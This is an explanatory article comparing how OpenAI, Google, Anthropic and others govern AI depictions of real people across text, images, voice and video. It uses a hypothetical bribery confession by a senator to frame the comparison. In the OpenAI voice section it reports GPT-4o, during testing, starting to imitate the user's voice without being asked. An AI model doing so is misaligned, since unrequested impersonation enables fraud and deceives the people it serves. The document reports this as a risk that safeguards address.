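# How AI assistants treat real people in text, images, audio and video

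## What consistency about real people means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini write text, and many can also generate images, speech and video. People use them to depict real people, including politicians, actors, dead relatives and classmates. The companies that run the assistants restrict some of these requests, and the restrictions can differ by medium. For example, an assistant may write a satirical speech for a named politician but decline to generate an image of the scene, read the speech in the politician's voice or make a video of it. Whether this is inconsistent depends on whether an assistant should give the same answer in every medium or apply the same rule, which can lead to different answers.

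### One senator, four requests

Suppose a user names a sitting US senator (any senator will do) and asks an assistant to show her confessing to taking a bribe. No such confession ever took place. The user asks for it in four forms:

- a written monologue in the first person
- a photograph of her confessing at a lectern
- a recording of the confession in her voice
- a video of her delivering it

In these matched requests, the person, the claim, the purpose and the user stay the same, and only the form of the answer changes. A still photograph has no sound, so something in the frame has to convey the senator's confession, such as a caption or a signed statement in her hand. Without that, the picture only shows her at a lectern, with no accusation. The level of detail also matters, because a page of monologue can include who paid and how much, which a ten-second clip would probably leave out.

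Changing one other thing at a time shows what the decision depends on. The user might label the piece as satire, with a title line above the monologue, a caption across the photograph, a spoken notice at the start of the recording and text on screen throughout the video. The confession is still false, but the audience now knows it is, which matters a lot in American law. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against the preacher Jerry Falwell, who had sued *Hustler* magazine over a parody of him. It held that the First Amendment protects a parody of a public figure that no one could reasonably take as true, even one meant to cause distress.

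Or the user might replace the senator with a private person, such as the purchasing manager of a small firm who supposedly took money from a supplier. The public has little interest in mocking him, and he has no press office to put out a denial.

In a third variation, the person is a friend of the user and has agreed to play a crook for a birthday joke. Real consent removes most of the objection, but an assistant cannot easily tell whether the friend has given it. The assistant could take the user's word, or a stricter service could have the friend register a face and voice and decide who may use them. The original version and its three variations make sixteen requests in all.

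### Real people and their likenesses

An identifiable real person is an actual person, living or dead, whom an audience could recognise from the output, even if it does not name them. "The senior senator from Ohio" identifies exactly one person, and a picture can do the same through costume and setting. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) recounts a case about a robot with blonde hair and a long gown that turned large letters on a game-show set. A federal appeals court found that the robot evoked the television personality Vanna White strongly enough for her to bring a claim, although neither her name nor her picture appeared. An assistant can portray an invented senator confessing to anything, as long as she has no real counterpart.

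A person's likeness is the set of features by which others recognise them, chiefly face, body and voice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) use the word similarly, for a person's "photorealistic image or voice" among other things. By this definition, the photograph, the recording and the video all reproduce the senator's likeness, but the monologue does not, because it uses her name and perhaps her turns of phrase without her face or voice. A rule about likeness therefore barely applies to the monologue, while a rule against defamation applies to all four requests. Much of the difference between media can come from which of these two kinds of rule a company uses. The term "digital replica" also excludes text, since the U.S. Copyright Office uses it for video, images and audio that realistically but falsely depict someone.

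A public figure is a person whose role or fame makes public comment on them expected. A senator plainly qualifies, but other cases are harder, and companies and courts draw the line in different places. The distinction matters in American defamation law because a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, while a private person can win by proving less. In 1976 the Supreme Court decided that Mary Alice Firestone, who had married an heir, was not a public figure because she had no special prominence in the affairs of society and had not thrust herself into a controversy to influence its outcome. By that reasoning, being in the news does not by itself make someone a public figure. An assistant that allows satire of public figures still has to decide whether a school-board member, or someone whose video went viral once, counts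 as one.

Rules on likeness also differ in who has to act first. An opt-out rule lets users depict a person until that person objects, while an opt-in rule requires the person's agreement first. In October 2025 OpenAI's video app Sora had an opt-in policy for the voice and likeness of living people, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). The policy did not cover the dead, and the families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. complained to the company. Under an opt-out rule, the person depicted has to find out about the depiction before objecting to it. The senator's staff might manage that, but the purchasing manager might never hear of the video. Neither rule is normal for writing, since nobody expects a journalist or a novelist to get a senator's permission before writing about her.

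### What goes in, what comes out, and what does the work

The output medium is the form of what the assistant produces. The input medium is the form of what the user sends, and it can differ from the output medium. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, the technical page for one of Google's models, lists text and video as both input and output but images as input only.

The distinction matters because a photograph raises different worries as an input than as an output. Someone who uploads a picture of a stranger and asks who it is wants the assistant to identify a person, which could help a stalker, while someone who asks for a picture of the senator wants it to fabricate a scene. An assistant can sensibly refuse the first request and grant the second, and that difference doesn't show whether it treats output media alike. OpenAI's usage policies have separate entries for facial recognition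 databases and the use of someone's likeness. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a safety document for its voice models, also lists speaker identification and impersonation as separate items that testers probed. Because of this distinction, the input has to stay the same across all four senator requests. If the user types the request for the monologue but uploads a portrait to get the video, the requests no longer match.

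An "assistant" is usually several systems behind one chat window. A language model handles the conversation, and other models make the pictures, speech or video, each with its own checks. *Google AI Models Explained* (Gonzales, 2026) describes how Google has used different model families for different jobs, with Gemini for writing and Veo for video. In ChatGPT, a request for a picture goes through a policy check before it reaches the image model, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes further checks on uploaded images and on the finished picture. The GPT-Live voice models have their own checks during a conversation and can hand harder work to OpenAI's other models. Each check is a safeguard layer, and any one can stop an answer that the language model would have given. So a company's rules for its language model do not settle what its product will do. OpenAI says in *Inside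 our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, "describes the model, not the entire product". The division between models is not permanent, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presents a single model meant to create anything from any kind of input, starting with video.

### The harms at stake

The most obvious harm is deception. People may believe the confession and vote, invest or send money because of it. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a robocall that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary. Deception is often accompanied by defamation, the damage a false statement does to someone's reputation. Defamation harms the senator rather than the audience, and a typed accusation can be enough to cause it.

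A fake nude of a classmate sexually humiliates her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. A person can also lose control over their likeness without any lie or insult, since even a flattering video makes them appear to say and do things they never chose. An actor told MPR News (2025) that they would hate to have an image of themselves circulating without their permission or control over the performance.

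Refusing too much also does harm, because satirists, artists and reporters lose work they had every right to make. A film-maker may want to dramatise a real bribery trial, or a reporter may want a reading of a confession that a senator made in court. Blanket bans on copied voices would also stop people who want their own voice back. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke and who used AI to release his first song in over a decade. These losses are easy to overlook because there is no victim to complain when a satire is never made.

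### Same answer or same standard

An assistant has same-answer consistency if it makes the same decision on a matched request in every medium. It has same-standard consistency if it applies the same test of harm, consent and purpose in every medium. An assistant can have either without the other.

An assistant might have a single test, which is to refuse if an audience could reasonably mistake the result for a record of something the senator really said, unless she has agreed to it. If readers would assume the monologue was invented, since anyone can type a speech and put a senator's name on it, but would see the photograph, the recording and the video as evidence, the assistant would write the monologue and refuse the other three. It would then have same-standard consistency but not same-answer consistency. If all four carried a satire label that nobody could miss, the same test would allow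 them all, and the assistant would have both kinds of consistency.

Another assistant refuses all four of the original requests, but for unrelated reasons. Its language model refuses to write the monologue because it would accuse a real person of a crime without evidence. Its picture, voice and video tools block any request involving a sitting politician, whether or not it includes a bribe. The original requests cannot reveal this difference, but a request for the senator opening a library can, because the assistant writes the scene and refuses to produce it as a picture, audio or video. Matching answers on one set of requests are therefore weak evidence of a common standard, and the variations are needed to find out why the assistant refused.

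Same-answer consistency is the easier of the two to check, because an observer only has to compare decisions. But an assistant can achieve it with a bad policy, such as refusing every request about a real person or granting them all. Requiring the same answer in every medium also assumes that the same confession does about as much harm on paper as on film, an empirical claim that may or may not be true.

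Same-standard consistency allows for such differences, but a company can achieve it on a technicality. Suppose a company applies the rule "no realistic depictions of real people without their consent" to every medium. If text never counts as a depiction, the rule only ever restricts images, audio and video. To prevent this, the standard has to be about harm, consent and purpose, and the medium can matter only through its effect on those. An assistant could then refuse a request because listeners would mistake the audio for the person's real voice, which can be tested, but not just because the request is for audio.

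A common standard can leave room for judgment. OpenAI describes using decision rubrics, lists of considerations for a model to weigh, to get consistent choices in grey areas without a single fixed rule. Its example concerns the side effects of a model's actions, but a rubric for real people could work the same way. The model would weigh the realism of the output, the person's consent and the purpose of the piece.

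A common standard does not always favour text, either. Suppose the user wants the senator's confession laid out as a press release on her official letterhead, with a date and a contact number. Readers could easily think it was real, so it fails the test that the monologue passed. A crude cartoon of the same confession would fool nobody. An assistant that writes the press release but refuses the cartoon is applying a rule about pictures, even if its published policy is about deception.

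## OpenAI's rules for text, images, voice and video

OpenAI has at some point offered products in all four media, so its rules for each can be compared within one company. It wrote the rules product by product, and they diverged. Between 2022 and 2026, it relaxed its limits on pictures of public figures, kept tight control over copied voices and required consent for video of living people. Since October 2025, one set of usage policies has covered every product, but the rules still differ by medium. Those differences could reflect one standard adapted to each medium or separate standards published together.

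### Early limits on faces and voices

In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that customers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. This is the oldest entry in the changelog of its usage policies. The current policies have no such limit on written formats.

OpenAI was more cautious with images than with text, and for longer. It tried to stop its DALL·E image models from producing any picture of a public figure, according to an OpenAI safety document that Willison quoted in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. That rule covered a picture of the senator opening a library as well as one of her confessing to a bribe, while no similar rule applied to writing about her.

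OpenAI decided early on to control which voices people could use. In September 2023 it gave ChatGPT a voice using Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from a sample of about 15 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company had begun choosing the preset voices that May, working with professional actors, talent agencies and casting directors. The public could pick only from these presets. A small group of outside testers got access to Voice Engine itself, but they had to agree not to impersonate anyone without explicit consent, as Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* (2024). OpenAI also watermarked the audio so that it could trace each clip.

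One of OpenAI's preset voices also led to a dispute. In May 2024 the company demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, with a preset called Sky, and many listeners thought they heard Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. OpenAI said that another actress had recorded Sky in her own natural voice, and it withdrew the preset. A rule about what users may request would not have prevented the dispute, because no user had asked for Johansson's voice. As with Vanna White and the robot, the complaint was about a resemblance, without any use of a name. The case also leaves open whether an actress's consent to the use of her own voice is enough when a more famous woman objects to how it sounds.

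During testing, GPT-4o also occasionally began imitating the user's voice without being asked. Futurism described a clip in which the assistant shouts "No!" for no clear reason and then continues in a voice like the user's. OpenAI wrote that synthetic voices could "facilitate harms such as an increase in fraud due to impersonation" and could help spread false information. *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (DailyAI, 2024) describes two measures against voice cloning. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a separate check that compared the model's speech with the chosen preset and stopped the answer if they did not match. This check was necessary because the model started the imitation unprompted, so screening users' requests could not have caught it.

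### Images move to an opt-out list

In March 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4o's image generation to ChatGPT and dropped its general ban on depicting public figures. The safety document in Willison's post says that the model can often depict a public figure from a typed request alone, and that OpenAI would not block such images of adults. Public figures who objected could opt out. The company still tried to block photorealistic images of famous minors, and erotic, violent or hateful images of anyone. It said it wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

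Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the reasoning at more length in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that OpenAI was generally moving from blanket refusals to preventing specific harms. On public figures, she wrote that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can be hard to separate. OpenAI wanted the same policy for everyone and did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection. An opt-out list let anyone the models could depict decide for themselves.

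Jang also argued that companies weigh the risks of new tools more carefully than the benefits. Her colleagues would catch themselves asking whether the world needed better memes if someone could use them to hurt people. She thought the question was unfair because people shouldn't have to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. She added that nobody sees the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents.

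The same essay contains OpenAI's clearest statement that pictures differ from words. Under the heading "Images are visceral", Jang wrote that images cross language barriers, provoke stronger and more varied emotions than text and can make a complex idea clear at once. She said her team therefore felt more weight on its decisions than at other launches. OpenAI chose a more permissive rule than it had before, even though these differences could support a stricter rule for pictures than for prose, because the power that makes a fake picture harmful also makes a satirical one worth having. Jang does not say how much more harm a picture does than a paragraph, so her essay cannot show how strict the rule for pictures should be.

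An opt-out list also protects some people better than others. The model can draw the senator from her name because it has learned her face from many photographs. Given the purchasing manager's name, it would draw a stranger, so he has little need of the list, but somebody could still upload his photograph. A reader commenting on Jang's essay asked how opting out would work for "normal" people, and OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) gave a partial answer that July. Users could edit a picture or video of a real person only with that person's explicit consent, so the rule for uploaded photographs was opt-in. Public figures who did not want the model to generate them from their names could opt out by filling in a form.

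For a while, OpenAI had two rules for the same typed request. Willison noted that the new image generator reached users gradually and that ChatGPT could still send requests to DALL·E, at first without showing which model had made the picture. Two people who asked for a picture of the same senator on the same day could therefore get different answers.

### Sora 2 and the disputes of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching sound, and an app for sharing clips. Users could record their face and voice as a "cameo" and decide who else could put them in a video. This opt-in policy covered only living people, and clips of dead public figures soon became common on the app.

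Martin Luther King Jr. became the best-known example. Some users made videos that his estate found disrespectful, and his daughter Bernice King asked people on social media to "Please stop", according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. In mid-October OpenAI paused videos of King at the estate's request. It still cited "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures, but accepted that estates could object. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the public has a strong interest in satire of a dead president, a grandchild's objection seems a weak reason to end it. OpenAI has never offered estates a similar veto over what ChatGPT writes about the people they represent.

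The actor Bryan Cranston's complaint was different because he was alive and had never opted in. The rule already forbade users from making videos with his face and voice, but the safeguards failed to stop them. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. Its president, Sean Astin, said that actors faced "massive misappropriation" of their identities, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Talent agencies had objected earlier. In a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2025), United Talent Agency called the use of its clients' likenesses without consent, credit or payment "exploitation, not innovation".

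On 20 October, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and three organisations representing agents issued a joint statement, according to MacRumors. OpenAI promised stronger safeguards and said that artists, performers and individuals would have "the right to determine how and whether they can be simulated". Taken literally, that promise is broader than anything in its image rules, because people who haven't heard of the opt-out form haven't decided whether they can be simulated.

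The statement did not say what OpenAI would change, as Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston*. The article also described the protection as covering people who had opted out, although the policy for living people was opt-in. The difference would have mattered a great deal to anyone less famous than Cranston, who had a union and an agency to protect his interests.

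### Characters, and why video had tighter rules

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, published on 23 March 2026, is much more specific. Cameos had become "characters", which covered a person's appearance and voice. The owner decided who could use the character and could withdraw permission at any time. Owners could also view and delete any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft. An optional stricter setting limited major changes to the owner's appearance and kept the owner out of embarrassing situations. OpenAI took measures to block depictions of public figures that didn't use their own characters. If the user had asked Sora for the senator's confession, it should have refused unless she had created a character of herself and given that user permission to use it.

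Users could also make videos of people who had no character by uploading a photograph, after attesting that everyone in it had agreed. Sora therefore used both of the ways of handling consent described in the example of the friend's birthday joke. A character is better evidence of consent, because the friend has made the recording in person, while an attestation is only the user's word. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, since it put tighter limits on videos made from photographs than on videos made with characters, and even tighter ones if the photograph showed a child or someone who looked young.

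The statement also says that Sora's policies were tighter than those for still images, because video looks more realistic and adds movement and sound. OpenAI therefore treated the same person differently depending on the output medium. Its reasons are sensible, since a video with sound can show the senator's lips forming the words and reproduce her voice, which a still image can't. But the statement doesn't include any measurement of how many more people a video would fool.

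Sora checked the request, several frames of the finished video and a transcript of the speech. A transcript can show that someone confesses to taking a bribe, but not whose voice is confessing. For that, Sora depended on other safeguards, such as the controls on characters and the block on public figures. OpenAI admitted that audio "raises the bar for safety" and that perfect protection was difficult. It also tried to block music that imitated living artists, and it accepted takedown requests.

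The March statement does not mention the dead. If the block on public figures included them, it replaced the October position on historical figures, since a dead person cannot record a character. If it did not, an estate such as King's still had to ask OpenAI to block the person's likeness. The question stopped mattering in practice when OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, less than five weeks after the statement.

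### The usage policies of November 2026

The current usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026. They contain one rule specifically about likeness, in the part on privacy. Users may not use a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule forbids a use only if the person hasn't consented and people could mistake the result for real. It therefore doesn't forbid a realistic video that the senator has approved, or a labelled satire of her. The word "including" means the rule could cover other kinds of likeness, but it doesn't forbid a crude cartoon, because nobody would mistake one for real.

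The rule applies equally to public figures and private people, in keeping with Jang's wish for one policy regardless of status. The purchasing manager gets the same protection as the senator, whose public role does not by itself give a user more freedom to fake her.

Written pieces fall under other parts of the document. One entry forbids threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation, and another forbids deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation. Both apply to every medium, but they are almost the only rules that limit text. The monologue presented as fact would be defamation. The press release on the senator's letterhead would also be deceit or impersonation, even though it contains no likeness. A separate ban on political campaigning and election interference could prohibit a piece that all the other rules allow, for instance if a rival's campaign ordered the satire.

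No entry on defamation or impersonation mentions consent. That makes sense for defamation, since people rarely agree to false accusations. The omission means that a novelist can write about the senator without asking her, while a film-maker who wants a realistic scene needs either her agreement or a way to make clear that the scene is invented.

According to the changelog, OpenAI adopted "a universal set of policies" for all its products and services on 29 October 2025. This was a change of approach, because in a January 2024 entry OpenAI had promised more guidance specific to each service. The change came nine days after the Cranston statement, though the changelog does not connect the two. The likeness rule was in the October 2025 version, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not list it among the changes. The same rule therefore applied to Sora for nearly six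 months and still applies now that the app has gone.

### Stricter terms for voices and uploads

The usage policies alone give a misleading picture of OpenAI's rules on voices. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated a week before the policies took effect, add rules for particular features. Customers may not use Prompt-to-Voice, which creates a synthetic voice from a written description, to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent and all necessary rights. This rule doesn't depend on whether listeners might be confused, so a satirist who labels the whole recording still needs the senator's permission.

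OpenAI goes further in its instructions for developers, telling customers to describe qualities such as pitch, accent and pace, and not to request an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character. All customers of its developer service can create a voice from a description, but only those OpenAI considers eligible can copy a real voice from a recording. To allow the copy, the speaker must read out a set sentence, available in sixteen languages, which in English begins "I am the owner of this voice". The process fails if the speaker departs from the script, and the sample to be copied must come from the same speaker.

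This is stronger proof of consent than OpenAI requires for pictures, where it has largely relied on the user's word. But it could exclude people who want their voice copied. Randy Travis used AI to sing again after a stroke had limited his speech, and someone in his position might not be able to read the sentence aloud. An estate could not authorise a copy of a dead person's voice this way, because the person has to read the sentence themselves.

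Ordinary ChatGPT users have fewer options. They talk to GPT-Live, the voice models that OpenAI introduced in July 2026. OpenAI's testers tried impersonation and voice cloning on the models with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and OpenAI reported that the models followed its policy on both by default. OpenAI intends its voice safeguards to be "on par with" those for text, with some additions. The system checks the user's and the model's speech during the conversation, and it can interrupt an answer, play a spoken warning or end the call. The aim of matching text is close to same-standard consistency, although it concerns safety in general rather than real people in particular.

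OpenAI's service terms place limits on ChatGPT's spoken answers that don't apply to its written ones. Users may use the spoken answers only for non-commercial purposes and may not distribute them as standalone recordings. A comedian could publish a satirical monologue about a senator that ChatGPT wrote, but not a recording of ChatGPT reading it, even in a preset voice that sounds nothing like the senator. OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide requires customers who build products with the company's speech tools to disclose that the voice is AI-generated.

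The service terms also have a rule for uploaded images and videos. Users may not reproduce anyone's likeness from them without express consent and all necessary rights. As with voices, the rule applies even if the result would not confuse anybody. Someone who uploads the senator's official portrait to make a picture of her therefore needs her permission, while someone who makes the same picture by typing her name is subject to the more flexible rule in the usage policies.

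Most of OpenAI's remaining video rules are also in these terms, which still mention the Sora feed and cameos more than six months after the app closed. A future video product would start under the likeness rule in the usage policies and the consent rule for uploads, unless OpenAI wrote new rules for it.

### What the Model Spec adds

The usage policies apply to users, while the Model Spec applies to the models. Its February 2025 version included instructions to protect people's privacy and always use the preset voice, as Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It also restricted sensitive personal data, though the model could still transform such data when the user supplied it, for example by translating a letter. This restriction was made mainly for text and covers true private facts more than invented confessions.

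The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* included a commitment to safeguard "individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". That wording fits the person using the assistant better than the person being asked about. Elsewhere the document recognises that an assistant can hurt someone outside the conversation, for example by mistakenly sharing inaccurate and damaging information about them, which social media may then amplify. A language model that gives a false account of a real bribery case would do this without using anyone's likeness, and even if the user meant no harm.

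OpenAI published the newest version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version groups its guidance under five values. Four of them concern following what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, and protecting human agency. The fifth, care, applies most obviously to real people. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as including attention to the circumstances of those affected by the model's work. The senator is affected by her fake confession even though she is not the user, so care gives the model a reason to consider her in any medium.

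The revision does not seem to have changed the policy on likeness. OpenAI's release notes, copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mention new guidance on context, memory, personalisation, human agency and oversight, and the retirement of most detailed style guidance, but not real people or voices. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. A realistic fabricated confession by a real senator, labelled as fake, would be a more useful example, because its value as satire would have to be weighed against the risk of deception.

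### One universal rule with stricter checks for video

A company can apply the same standard against confusing people to every medium and still refuse more videos than drawings. OpenAI's reasons for tightening Sora's rules fit this explanation, since realism, motion and sound could each make a fake more convincing.

Sora's actual rule is harder to defend in this way. It blocked public figures unless they had made a character, and the March statement included no exception for cartoons or labelled satire, both of which the usage policies would have allowed. Sora's videos also carried visible marks of their origin, which should have made confusion less likely. Consent alone decided whether a public figure could appear in a video, while under the usage policies it mattered only when a use could mislead people.

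OpenAI's image tool would draw a senator by default, whereas with video OpenAI prevented the depiction from being made. The likeness rule forbids using a person's likeness in confusing ways without consent, and a senator who has not filled in a form has not consented. For images, OpenAI left it to users not to pass off the result as real, and accepted that some would.

OpenAI could answer that its filters are imperfect. A filter cannot predict whether a user will keep a label on a clip or crop it out, and if a mistake does more harm with video than with a picture, a broad block on video may be the best way to apply the same standard to both. This is a good argument, but it depends on how much more harm a convincing video does, and OpenAI has only said that video is more realistic. The argument is also weaker for cartoons, which still look like cartoons after someone removes the label.

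The written usage policies therefore come close to applying the same standard in every medium. They address deception in all of them and also protect a person's likeness where the output includes one. The rules for individual products do not come close to a single standard, because consent is unnecessary, presumed or required depending on the medium and sometimes on whether the user uploaded a file. The table lists these product rules, which apply in addition to the usage policies.

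| Medium | Rule for real people | Consent model | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No defamation, harassment, deceit or impersonation | None required | People have a right to safety and should be able to make their own decisions |
| Images from a typed name (2025 guidance) | Adult public figures allowed, with limits on sexual, violent and hateful content | Opt-out | People should decide for themselves, and satire and education need room |
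| Images from an uploaded photograph | No reproduction of a likeness without express consent | Opt-in, mostly on the user's word | People are entitled to privacy |
| Voice | No imitation of named people, and copies only for eligible customers | Opt-in, with a recorded statement | Impersonation can lead to fraud and false information |
| Video in Sora (rules of March 2026, until the closure in April) | Public figures blocked unless they had made a character | Opt-in, through a character or the user's attestation | Video is more realistic and adds motion and sound |
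| Video since Sora | No reproduction of a likeness from uploads without express consent | Opt-in for uploads | None specific to video |

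## The published rules of Google, Anthropic and voice-cloning companies

Google, Anthropic and the voice company ElevenLabs each have a general policy for everything their tools produce, as OpenAI does. Google makes tools for all four media, Anthropic's assistant Claude mainly writes, and ElevenLabs started with synthetic speech. Where these companies treat media differently, they usually do so through something outside the general policy, such as a complaint form, a setting for developers or a check on uploaded recordings.

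### Google's general rule

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, applies the same rules to text, images, audio and video. It forbids "impersonating an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". A user breaks this rule only by both omitting the disclosure and intending to deceive. The rule therefore allows the labelled versions of the senator's confession in all four media, and forbids the unlabelled ones if the user wants people to believe them. The rule doesn't mention realism. It covers the dead, whom OpenAI's opt-in policy for Sora left out.

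Consent matters less in Google's policy, which forbids using personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent", so a user needs permission only where the law requires it. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A film-maker dramatising a real bribery trial might get such an exception, but couldn't be sure of it.

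Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, a separate document, set out what the assistant itself should avoid producing. They cover words and pictures together, since Gemini should not "describe or depict" gratuitous violence or explicit sexual acts. They treat media alike partly because they contain so little about real people, who have no section of their own. The closest rule bans malicious attacks, bullying and threats against individuals. Another bans factual errors, but only those that could damage someone's health, safety or finances. A false confession that ruins the senator's reputation would probably fall outside that rule in any medium.

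In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. When Google began restoring the feature that August, it said it did not support photorealistic images of identifiable people. Gemini could still write about them. Google's current guidelines do not contain the image rule.

In 2025, developers who built on Google's image model Imagen and video model Veo could also use a setting called personGeneration to block people entirely, allow only adults or allow people of any age. The setting did not distinguish real people from invented ones, so a developer who blocked people also blocked a fictional senator. Google's cloud service had a separate filter for photorealistic images of celebrities. If an app built on these models refuses to show a senator, the reason may therefore be the developer's choice of setting rather than Google's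 own rules. Gemini had no equivalent setting for text, where it would be of little use because a model that could not mention people could hardly summarise the news.

### Complaints about copied faces

Consent matters more in Google's enforcement of its policy than in the policy's text. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of a privacy violation, but the policy itself has no such condition. If "image" means a person's likeness, Google could object to a labelled picture of the senator while accepting the labelled monologue. Google does not explain the difference between the two documents.

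People can also complain if someone else has used the Gemini app to generate or alter their likeness without their explicit consent. Google accepts these complaints only for images and videos. The person complaining must be at least 18, sign in with a personal account, upload the image or video and take a selfie to prove that they are the person shown. An automated system then checks whether Google's AI made the file and rejects the complaint if it did not. If Google upholds a complaint, it may block or restrict the responsible user's account. Getting the content removed requires a different process.

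The senator could use this form for the photograph or the video but not for the recording or the monologue. Google says it doesn't accept audio files "at this time", which suggests a practical limit more than a view that copied voices matter less. A selfie would also be poor proof that a voice belongs to the person complaining. The purchasing manager can also use the form, but he first has to find the picture and get a copy of it. The general policy forbids deceptive impersonation of the dead, but a dead person's family cannot pass the selfie check on their relative's behalf.

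### A stricter rule for advertisements

In November 2026, Google added a note to its advertising policy to make clear that advertisers may not use AI to impersonate public figures, even if the ad discloses it. *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google called this a clarification and said enforcement would not change. The note does not distinguish between text, images, audio and video.

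A label can make an impersonation acceptable under Google's general policy but not in an ad. Google's note gives no reason, but an obvious one is that an ad can profit from a famous person's apparent endorsement even if a small label says the person never gave it. The rule depends on the purpose of the piece, so it is compatible with same-standard consistency. It also covers only public figures, so an ad featuring the purchasing manager would fall under other rules.

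Google's YouTube has a separate *Impersonation policy* that specifically mentions using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness so that a channel appears to belong to that person or have their approval. When YouTube reviews a removal request, it considers whether the material is parody or satire and whether it shows public officials. A clearly labelled satirical video of the senator could therefore be acceptable to make in Gemini and post on YouTube, but not to run as an ad.

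### Anthropic's rules on deception

Anthropic's rules on real people mostly concern text because Claude mostly produces text. Claude can also write code that draws charts and simple pictures, and in 2025 Anthropic added spoken conversations in a choice of preset voices. Users can also have Claude write a script or a prompt for another company's video generator, so Anthropic has reason to cover other media too.

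Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids impersonating real people to attribute content to them falsely or mislead audiences about its origin. It does not forbid "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The rule applies to every medium and depends on whether the audience knows that the content does not really come from the person impersonated.

Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited impersonation "without consent or legal right", but the current rule leaves out that wording, so consent matters less. A friend's agreement to play a crook no longer excuses a piece that misleads other people, and a senator's objection does not rule out a clearly labelled satire. OpenAI's likeness rule, by contrast, allows a realistic video that the senator has approved, even if viewers think it is genuine. Anthropic's rule could forbid a script for the same video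 if the user meant to mislead viewers about where it came from.

Anthropic also prohibits users from creating political content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official. Its examples include fabricated statements, endorsements and synthetic media without a disclosure, so the rule covers written statements as well as fake videos. The press release on the senator's letterhead breaks this rule. The purchasing manager is not an official, so only the general rule against impersonation covers him.

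Anthropic's reasons for revising the policy include deception through text. The company reported in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic had already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across several sections, so it brought them together. These campaigns are evidence that people can use an assistant to deceive the public without copying anyone's face or voice, but they don't show whether a fake confession does as much damage in writing as on film.

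The new policy is looser in some ways. It drops the 2024 version's ban on promoting a political candidate, so Claude may write a persuasive speech for the senator's campaign if it isn't misleading, whereas OpenAI prohibits political campaigning. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, found that Anthropic had also removed automated publishing from its list of high-risk uses. The previous version required human review and a disclosure that AI was involved. A news site may now publish Claude's account of a real bribery case without either, though the ban on misleading information about a person still applies.

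Anthropic's exception for satire is part of its rule on impersonation. A separate rule forbids using Claude to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" individuals and has no such exception. Plenty of political satire is meant to humiliate its target, and Anthropic does not say how far a labelled monologue can go before it breaks this second rule.

The policy also restricts using facial recognition to collect biometric data without permission or to track people without their consent. Anthropic went further in July 2024, when it instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to behave as if it were face blind and not to identify anyone from their face in an uploaded image. These rules concern what a user sends, so they do not affect whether Claude will write about a person the user names.

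### Claude's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic also publishes *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on its vision for the model. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it.

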